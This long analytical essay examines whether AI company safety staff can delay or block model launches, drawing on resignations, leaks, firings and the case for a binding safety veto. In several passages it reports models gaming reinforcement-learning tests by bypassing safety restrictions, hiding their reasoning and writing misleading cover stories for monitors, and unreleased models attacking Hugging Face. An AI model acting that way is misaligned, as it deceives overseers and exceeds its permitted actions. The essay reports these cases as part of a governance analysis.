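The employees were numerous, their skills were scarce, and Microsoft had offered them jobs at the same pay. They also had money at stake if Altman stayed away, because his dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some signatories reportedly had little desire to work for Microsoft, but the directors would have lost nearly half the company even if half of them had been bluffing.

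The threat is not known to have changed any launch decision, but it did change who oversaw launches. Altman regained the final say within management, while Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, the directors who had reportedly found out about the unapproved GPT-4 features and the Indian test, left the board.

Staff who want to stop a launch would struggle to repeat this success. In November 2023 employees could protect the value of their shares by signing, whereas staff trying to hold back a profitable model would have to persuade colleagues to put that value at risk.

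### Jan Leike and the terms for leaving

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024, two days after OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o. He then wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI broke up the team.

His resignation came too late to affect the launch of GPT-4o, and he didn't ask OpenAI to withdraw the model. It may have had a slower effect, as OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee 11 days after his criticism. But the board didn't say it was responding to him, and the start of training for the next frontier model was reason enough to set one up.

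Leike's departure also drew attention to OpenAI's exit papers, which included a promise never to criticise the company. Employees who refused to sign risked losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later raised the Indian test, had refused. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. The company dropped it and released former employees from the promise.

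This was a success for staff and former staff, though it concerned contracts and not a model. An employee who resigns over a launch still gives up her unvested shares, but she can now criticize the launch without losing her vested ones.

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted companies to tolerate open criticism and not to retaliate against people who disclosed risks publicly after other channels had failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories didn't ask any company to hold back a model. Platformer criticised them for offering few details, although they had complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Giving details may expose an employee to dismissal or a lawsuit, but without them a company can easily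 welcome the warning and then ignore it.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to age-verified adults. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led OpenAI's product policy team, told colleagues she opposed the plan. She feared the feature would harm users and that OpenAI couldn't reliably keep adult content away from teenagers. She also thought the company's measures against child exploitation material were too weak, according to *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

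OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, telling her that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and an OpenAI spokeswoman said that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. The timing doesn't settle whether OpenAI's account is true. Other employees had also criticised adult mode, and the report doesn't mention any of them being dismissed, which slightly favours the company's account. But she was a vice president, so her objection would have been harder to ignore than theirs.

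The opposition continued without Beiermeister. OpenAI's advisory council on well-being unanimously opposed the feature, and one member warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Her worry about teenagers was evidently well founded, because OpenAI's age check mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate across all of them would have let in 12 million.

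After two delays, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026, as the Financial Times first reported. It is unclear how much staff influenced the decision. Employees had asked whether erotica fitted OpenAI's mission, and investors thought the possible profit didn't justify the risk to its reputation, according to an AFP report, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*. TechSpot reported instead that OpenAI was refocusing on other products. The company had given the same reason for closing its video app Sora two days before the news about adult mode, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

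These explanations are compatible. A company short of time and computing power will first drop the products that cause it the most trouble, and the objectors had made adult mode troublesome. If investors had strongly supported the idea, OpenAI might well have fixed the age check and launched it. Staff influence was probably strongest here because the objections coincided with a commercial reason to stop.

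Researchers also objected before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra that September, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). They had test results on that specific model before its planned launch, so management could act without anyone threatening to resign.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and Jacob Coxon

In July 2026 several of the AI industry's most senior figures signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They wrote that society might need the option of more time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, but that competition made it hard for a company to slow down alone, according to insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, a Greek news report.

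Most joint letters come from people who lack the power to do what they ask, but Amodei could have delayed an Anthropic model himself. The statement was probably an attempt to persuade governments and competitors, so that a company that slowed down wouldn't lose customers to one that didn't. No launch is known to have changed because of it. OpenAI paused some work that month, but the attack on Hugging Face is enough to explain the pause.

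Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In seven posts he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. He urged researchers at AI companies to "call for different conditions" and suggested that slowing the race might require agreements between competitors or a temporary ban on some advances, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

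Some of Coxon's colleagues supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hubinger thought the company was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Anthropic would find it hard to dismiss Coxon as uninformed when one of its own senior safety researchers agreed with him.

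*I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation. But Amodei responded that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. paddo concluded that the two had never really disagreed about the facts. A resignation can embarrass a company by exposing something its leaders deny, but it has less force when the chief executive accepts the warning and argues for carrying on anyway.

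Publicity on this scale also invites suspicion, because a company that sells powerful technology may gain from frightening stories about its power. Coxon anticipated this and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His resignation is some evidence that he was sincere. But a wide readership doesn't show that a warning is right, and Coxon's was too general for readers to test against a particular model.

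Coxon acknowledged that his departure wouldn't slow the race by itself, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Anthropic kept releasing models that autumn, and public accounts don't connect its training delay in November with him. He might have had more effect on a launch by naming a model and what Anthropic should fix before releasing it, but he seems to have wanted something larger that no single company could give him.

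### Leaks about models before release

A leak can reach the public while a company is still deciding what to do. On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported concerns about a technique OpenAI had used in Astra. The technique, a looped Transformer, runs data through the same network layers repeatedly before the model writes anything, so more of its reasoning can happen where nobody can read it.

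OpenAI still released Astra two days later, even though it was better at avoiding monitoring, as Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) noted. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. The leak started a debate about future models but doesn't appear to have changed this launch.

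On 24 November, Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a much broader account based on more than two dozen sources. Mills reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

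The sources gave two technical reasons. More capable models get better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning, sometimes by bypassing safety restrictions. The most advanced internal models also sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If these accounts are right, a safety review can't rely on a model's account of its reasoning, which makes it harder to approve any launch with confidence.

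Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson warned about the risks of internal use and said the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Neither spokesperson, as Mills quotes them, disputed that the models are hard to control. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the Axios report did not name the employees and included no response from executives to the accusation about profits.

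Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and paused some releases. Anthropic's spokesperson had already told Mills about a delay to a recent model's training, so the company had made at least that decision before the article appeared. OpenAI had also already announced its new reviews, on 18 November. The article may have affected the pause in releases or encouraged Anthropic to announce everything sooner, but there is no public evidence of either.

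The leak reached people who could put pressure on the companies from outside. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans should hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act. In premarket trading that day, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time, though the leak may not have been the cause. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its staff can alarm shareholders as well as the public.

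### Selective leaks and guarded colleagues

Anonymous sources may not represent their colleagues. Suppose that 100 of Brackwater's 1,000 employees think its new model is unsafe. If 20 of them talk to a reporter, but only 9 of the other 900 do, then 20 of her 29 sources (69%) think the model is unsafe, compared with 10% of the staff. She could report every conversation accurately and still mislead readers about opinion inside the company. The 100 might still be right, especially if they are the people who tested the model.

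Leaks can also make managers share less. If Brackwater's test results appear in a newspaper, the chief executive may limit the next set to five people. That would prevent another leak, but it would also exclude colleagues who might have noticed a mistake. Outside testers may lose access for the same reason.

OpenAI dismissed three safety team members around the beginning of October 2026, which shows how badly trust can break down. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

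The three gave their own accounts on 8 October. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which had investigated the attack, although talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its models think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the email for recruiting, and she had asked for the access to be removed.

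All three denied leaking the concerns about Astra. In a joint letter to the Safety and Security Committee, they wrote that OpenAI's handling of their dismissal was making former colleagues "afraid to speak". They said they had talked to outside organisations in coordination with directors and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, and Wang said that its leaders claimed to agree strongly with the letter.

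Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. A company has to be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, including those who work on safety. But colleagues who don't know exactly what the three were dismissed for can't tell how to avoid being dismissed themselves, so the cautious response is to say less to both reporters and METR. OpenAI could reassure them by explaining which kinds of contact with outside testers it allows, without disclosing the details of the three cases.

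In an earlier dispute of this kind, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He later said the company had accused him of leaking after he shared a document with outside researchers. He had also warned the board about weak security. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi stressed that the detailed account was Aschenbrenner's own. OpenAI denied that his warning had led to his dismissal.

### The loss of cautious staff

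Companies also lose cautious people who leave without a public protest. OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026 (Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). The company's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July during a wider leadership change (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026). Its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year (The Irish Times, *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, 2026). Neither is known to have resigned over a particular launch.

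Experienced reviewers know which past warnings turned out to be right and which executives will listen. If they resign, their successors need time to learn this, and may get the job partly because they are easier to work with. People who urge safety staff to resign on principle should consider this, particularly if the next dangerous model is only months away.

However, how much a departure weakens a safety team depends on who replaces the person leaving. Saachi Jain was head of safety systems by September. Heidecke had left two months earlier, but the safety team evidently still raised its concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra.

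## Arguments for and against a binding veto

Dissent and resignation change a launch only if executives give way. Under a binding veto, management could not override a reviewer's refusal. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to adopt something close to this by ending management's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

The argument for a binding veto has four premises:

1. The people who decide on launches gain from launching.
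2. Safety staff know the risks better than those people do.
3. If safety staff refused a launch, the refusal would hold.
4. The result would be safer overall.

There is good public evidence for the first and some for the second. The other two rest mostly on judgement, because no large AI developer is known to have given its safety staff such a veto.

### What executives gain from a launch

A launch brings in revenue and helps a company raise money. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and xAI had raised $20 billion, even as their leaders called for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". Employees of leading AI companies told Mills that executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

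Executives also lose if a launch goes badly, which should make them careful, but their company may pay for only part of the harm. Suppose again that Brackwater can spend $20 million on a month's delay that would halve the risk of a $500 million incident. The delay is worthwhile if the risk is above 8%. But if Brackwater would pay only $100 million of the harm and outsiders would bear the rest, the delay saves the company money only if the risk is above 40%. At any risk between 8% and 40%, a well-informed executive who considers only the company's interests will launch, even though the delay would be better overall.

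Some executives do give up money for safety, but this doesn't refute the first premise, because a veto matters only when executives want to launch and reviewers don't. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that several such decisions involved sacrifices but thought that other considerations had forced the company to make some of them.

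### Knowledge and accountability

Safety staff usually know more than executives about what a model can do, but they don't all draw the same conclusions. According to Mills, some insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic think researchers can solve the problem of controlling the most advanced models, while others want the companies to stop training new ones. If one person had the veto, a launch might depend on which view that person held.

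A safety reviewer's advantage in knowledge may also shrink as models improve. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". A deceived reviewer might know no more about a model's dangers than the chief executive. But a reviewer who knew her tests were unreliable would still have a good reason to hold back a model that might do severe harm.

A safety reviewer who understands the risks perfectly may still not be the right person to decide whether a model launches. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, and shareholders can replace directors, but a head of safety who blocks a useful product doesn't answer to either group in the same way. OpenAI's 2025 framework follows this principle by leaving "accepting any residual risks" to management.

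Others want the public to have the final say through government. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei supports giving government the power to stop dangerous models. On this view, a staff veto only moves the decision from one unelected group to another.

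The best reply is that executives answer mainly to shareholders, who are not the only people at risk. Brackwater could also make its head of safety accountable by requiring her to give the directors written reasons for a refusal and allowing them, but not the chief executive, to overrule her. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes close to this arrangement because its members are directors. Amodei wrote that "passing laws can take time", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, so a company veto could be useful until government acts. How to weigh accountability against expertise is a matter of judgement.

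### Whether a refusal would hold

A veto achieves little if the person who holds it never wants to use it. If Brackwater's chief executive appoints the head of safety, he can choose someone who is honest but lenient. Suppose each qualified candidate would refuse a launch above a certain risk limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 0% and 20%. A candidate chosen at random would have a limit of 10% on average. If the chief executive interviews five candidates and picks the most lenient, that person's limit will be about 17% on average (20 × 5/6).

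OpenAI's management chooses the members of the Safety Advisory Group, so a veto would not make the group independent. It might even make things worse, because outsiders would find a compliant reviewer's approval more reassuring if that reviewer had the power to block a launch.

Someone other than the chief executive could appoint the reviewer for a long term and with protection against dismissal. But then the appointer's independence matters as much as the reviewer's. Most directors of the OpenAI Foundation, for example, also sit on the board of the company that sells the models.

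A company can also change the rule that gives a reviewer the power to block a launch. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level protections but had not defined the fourth level as fully as promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level, but Obsolete noted that it lacked the detailed warning signs in the original promise.

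Anthropic says it broke no rule still in force. A reviewer who cited the 2023 promise to try to delay the launch would have had nothing to enforce. A veto is therefore more likely to last if the company cannot change the rule without outside consent.

### Useful and harmless models

A binding veto would also block some harmless models. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease only a few years before doctors could cure it. If AI speeds up medical research as much as Amodei expects, people could die because a useful model was held back, and it would be hard to identify them.

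Suppose 5 in every 100 models are dangerous, and a reviewer blocks four of them along with a tenth of the 95 harmless ones. About 70% of the models she blocked (9.5 of 13.5, on average) would be harmless. Her veto would still do more good than harm if releasing a dangerous model were at least 2.4 times as bad as blocking a harmless one (9.5 ÷ 4).

That condition is easy to meet for the harms covered by OpenAI's framework, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is much harder to meet when the reviewer's concern is a chatbot's irritating manner. This is a reason to limit a binding veto to severe risks. Brackwater could also let each refusal lapse after 60 days unless the reviewer renewed it with reasons, so that a mistaken refusal would usually delay a product by two months instead of ending it.

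Nobody knows how often launch decisions are wrong, because developers don't publish a record of the launches they refused and what happened afterwards. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse after holding back GPT-2 for nine months, but that is only one case, and the model was far weaker than today's.

The conclusion also does not follow from the fourth premise alone. A company that released nothing would pose very little risk to its customers, but it would also give them no benefit. Supporters of a veto must therefore judge how much benefit is worth giving up for a given reduction in risk.

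### If a rival releases instead

A veto at one company doesn't stop another from releasing a similar model. OpenAI allowed for this in an April 2025 clause that lets it relax its safeguards after a less careful competitor's release, as long as the overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise. The clause is about "marginal risk", the danger OpenAI's release would add to what already exists.

Before using the clause, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done. It must also share information to show that its own safeguards are still stronger. Even when OpenAI doesn't use the clause, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The clause may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework.

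Suppose releasing Brackwater's model with a weak filter would raise the yearly chance of a serious cyberattack from 1% to 3%. If a rival has already released a similar model, the chance may already be 3%, and Brackwater's launch might raise it only to 3.2%. A veto would then prevent only a tenth as much risk as it would have without the rival's release. But if ten companies each launched because their own increase was small, they could together add another two percentage points. Who decides that an increase is too small to matter is therefore important. Management decides under the 2025 framework, but the reviewer would decide under a binding veto.

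Competition also led Anthropic to drop a rule that could have stopped its own work. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic removed this pledge on 24 February 2026. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report by TIME, says that Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously. It commits Anthropic to matching or surpassing its competitors' safety efforts. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the new policy replaces a fixed trigger for stopping training with more flexible responses.

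Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Firstpost. The company mainly argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change from inside Anthropic, added that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. In the discussion of that piece, however, one reader quoted an earlier promise to delay "if needed" and thought it would be odd to read this as depending on whether other companies delayed too.

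Anthropic's argument is strongest for dangers that a rival would create anyway. If two companies have equally capable models, a criminal whom one turns away can go to the other. The argument is weaker for harm that a company's model causes by itself. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests, and stopping those tests would have prevented that attack whatever Anthropic or Google was doing.

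Several people in the industry think companies should slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies can each launch now or wait. Each values the outcome at 3 if both wait and 2 if both launch. If only one launches, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by launching, whatever the other does, so both launch and get 2, even though both prefer 3. A binding veto at one company could leave it with 1. Binding vetoes at both could give each of them 3, provided that each could check that the other's veto was binding.

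Amodei's September essay called for this kind of coordination. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, but he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the pace of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states.

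A coordinated pause faces serious obstacles. Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent one. Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump had rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times had condemned the proposal as a way to preserve American dominance. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму* reports that OpenAI proposed in November that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, partly so that cautious companies wouldn't lose out commercially.

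Amodei also thinks that one careful company can influence the others. In his November essay, he said that he had told new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that competitors then became more interested in those practices. He thought the leading company had the most influence of this kind, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep up with its rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replied that a company that races to set an example also makes the others race, and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

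No one has tested how much safer or more dangerous the world becomes when a leading company holds back a model on its own. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and had a replacement on sale seven weeks later, which suggests that a company can survive a short refusal to launch. It doesn't show whether a company could survive a refusal that lasted a year.

### Models that stay inside the company

If a head of safety blocks a launch, the company's own staff can still use the model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since unreleased models carried it out.

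Some people at the AI companies want to keep the most powerful models internal. The companies could still offer outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk, who leads xAI, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company can watch its own employees more closely than millions of customers, but the public would lose most of the benefits and still face the danger that a model might escape. The Tennessee Holler, a critic cited by IBTimes UK, questioned why companies should keep power and funding for models they considered too dangerous to release.

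A veto that covered only launches could increase the danger. Suppose Brackwater has set aside half of its computers to serve customers. If the head of safety blocks the launch, the chief executive may use those computers to build the next model faster, with help from the blocked model. This is a guess about how executives would react, but it is a reason to extend the veto to internal use of the model.

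OpenAI already requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, even if it never releases them. By contrast, thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin complained that a compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its main policy contained nothing binding on internal deployment.

A complete ban on internal use would also stop safety researchers from studying the model, which Amodei considers one of the main reasons to slow down. Brackwater could instead let the researchers study it on isolated computers while barring its programmers from using the model for ordinary work or to build a successor.

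Launching a model that is already dangerous inside the company would add the danger of misuse by customers without removing the internal danger. An executive might still cite Anthropic's warning about internal models to argue that the company may as well sell such a model.

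## What evidence shows that a safety team delayed a launch

Showing that a safety team delayed a model requires evidence that the team could stop the launch, that the launch came late, and that the team's objection made it late. People often prove one of these and assume the rest. For example, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026), a conservative commentary, concluded that the company had declined to ship a model "its own safety team wouldn't clear". OpenAI had announced only that the model fell short of its standards, and under its 2025 framework the safety staff advise management, which decides whether to clear a model.

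### Power, delay and cause

Proving that a team can stop a launch requires a binding text and somebody who can enforce it. OpenAI's memorandum with California is better evidence than a company policy, because the state's attorney general can go to court to enforce it, whereas a company can usually rewrite its own policy. Past delays are weak evidence of this power, since a chief executive may have followed advice she was free to ignore. The absence of delays is also weak evidence that a team lacks this power, because a committee with a firm veto may never have had a reason to use it.

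Proving that a launch came late requires a dated plan from before the delay and a later release of the same product. Companies often change their plans, so anyone who picks the starting date afterwards can make a delay look long or short.

The hardest thing to prove is that the safety team's objection caused the delay. This requires a record showing that the team objected before the company decided to delay, and good grounds for ruling out other explanations. The timing matters because a chief executive who has already postponed a faulty product may then ask the safety team for a memo that gives a more respectable reason for the delay.

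Even a genuine objection from a safety team may not have delayed the launch. Suppose Brackwater's head of safety asks for six more weeks to build a filter, and Brackwater launches six weeks late. If the computers it needs to serve customers also arrived six weeks late, the model would have launched on the same day without her objection. If the computers were two weeks late, her objection caused four of the six weeks of delay.

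### Ranking the evidence

Evidence is strong if it would turn up much more often when a claim is true than when it is false. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a safety objection or an unfinished feature delayed Brackwater's model. Brackwater would cite safety 90% of the time if an objection was the cause, but might still cite it 60% of the time if an unfinished feature was, because safety sounds better. Hearing the company cite safety should therefore raise the outsider's estimate of the probability that an objection caused the delay only from 50% to 60% (0.9 ÷ 1.5).

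A memo of objection dated before the decision is much stronger evidence. Suppose such a memo becomes public in 20% of the cases in which an objection caused the delay, and in 2% of the others. Seeing one would raise the probability that an objection caused the delay from 50% to 91% (0.20 ÷ 0.22). Not seeing one would lower it only to 45%, because companies keep most memos private either way. The lack of a published objection is therefore weak evidence that nobody objected.

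The table ranks common kinds of evidence by how well they can establish that an objection caused a delay.

| Evidence, strongest first | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents from before the decision | Who objected, when and to what | Somebody chose which documents to release, and a schedule may give a date without a reason |
| Sworn testimony | What a named person did or heard | Witnesses answer only the questions that lawyers ask |
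| Outside evaluators' reports | Whether the danger was real | Evaluators may not know who made the decision, or may not be free to publish it |
| Press reports from unnamed staff | That a dispute took place | The sources may be untypical, and many articles may repeat one report |
| System cards | What the tests found and which safeguards followed | The developer writes them, and a cancelled model may never get one |
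| Company statements | That the launch came late | The company can choose the most flattering reason |

The order would be different if the question were only whether a launch came late. A company statement is often good evidence of that, because the company is admitting that it missed a date.

A system card can also be stronger evidence than its place in the table suggests if it includes information unwelcome to the developer. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version. But most cards describe models that the company launched, so they mostly record objections that it overcame rather than ones that stopped a launch.

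Outside evaluators have recently gained more access. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models from inside the company. Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. The terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not to request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

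The rule on conversations with employees matters more here, because an evaluator would probably hear about a reviewer's objection in one. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to attest to the objection, Apollo could say so, and readers would at least know that something was missing.

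### Questions to ask

These questions cover all three claims:

1. Who could have refused the launch, under which text, and who could have enforced the refusal?
2. What launch date had the company set before the delay?
3. When did it release the product, and was it the same product?
4. Who objected, to what, and was that before the decision?
5. What else was unfinished or had gone wrong at the time?
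6. Who is telling the story, and what do they gain from it?

### The committee's two requests

Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had formally requested two delays. His testimony is strongest on the first and fourth questions, because the committee's power rests on an agreement with a state government and Kolter leads the committee.

He spoke of requests, which management might have refused. But Not For Private Gain also quotes his testimony that the committee's questions had delayed models "as well", which implies that the formal requests had succeeded too.

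The second and third questions have no answer, because the public doesn't know which models Kolter meant. His two requests may not be the two delays of OpenAI's open-weight model in 2025. Altman gave a research reason for the first delay, and OpenAI released many models in the almost two years between the committee's creation and Kolter's testimony. Without a date, nobody can check whether something else would have delayed the same launch.

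Lawyers might have established the dates in a different trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers in this one early on, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, so the lawyers had limited room to ask what was wrong with a particular model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

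Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reported that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. A named official explained what was wrong with the model, but the evidence is weaker on who stopped the launch. OpenAI may have fixed the pass mark months earlier, in which case the model could have failed without anybody having to object. If the results were borderline, somebody had to judge them, and the safety team's opinion may have been decisive. The official's statement, which CBS News quoted, is consistent with both explanations.

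OpenAI also had less to lose by dropping the model because it had other new ones. It had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range the week before, and a spokesperson said more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. An executive might drop one doubtful model on mild advice that she would reject if it were the company's only new product.

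OpenAI could probably show whether a safety team delayed GPT-6.1 Astra by releasing a document it already has. In its framework, OpenAI commits to recording the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. If the group reviewed the model, a dated recommendation against release and a record of management's subsequent decision would be much better evidence than any interview.

### Meta's Muse agent

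On 15 September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), a Telugu news report, reproduces his post in English.

The Muse product that Zuckerberg said Meta delayed is a personal AI agent that connects to a user's apps and can send emails, make payments and book travel. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad* (2026) correctly described it as an agent, while some coverage, including ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), called it a model. Meta's Muse Spark models have a similar name, but Meta had been releasing those since April. The delay was therefore to a product, and Meta may have had no objection to the model inside it.

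There is decent evidence that Meta postponed Muse. Vishal Shah, its vice-president of AI products, said the company had delayed the release in April to make the agent more secure, according to *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on the 8 September launch. He said this a week before Zuckerberg's post and four days before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, so Meta didn't invent the delay to answer Amodei. But Meta also had a reason to advertise the agent's security on launch day.

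The length of the delay depends on which planned launch date it is measured from. Shah may have meant that Meta had planned to launch in April, or that it decided in April to postpone a later launch. In May, Mann's *Meta Is Building an AI Agent Called 'Hatch'* reported that Meta aimed to test the agent, then known internally as Hatch, inside the company by the end of June. If those tests had not yet begun, a public launch was unlikely to have been close in April. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI agent plans reportedly include an OpenClaw competitor*, Mann's report put the launch closer to the end of the year.

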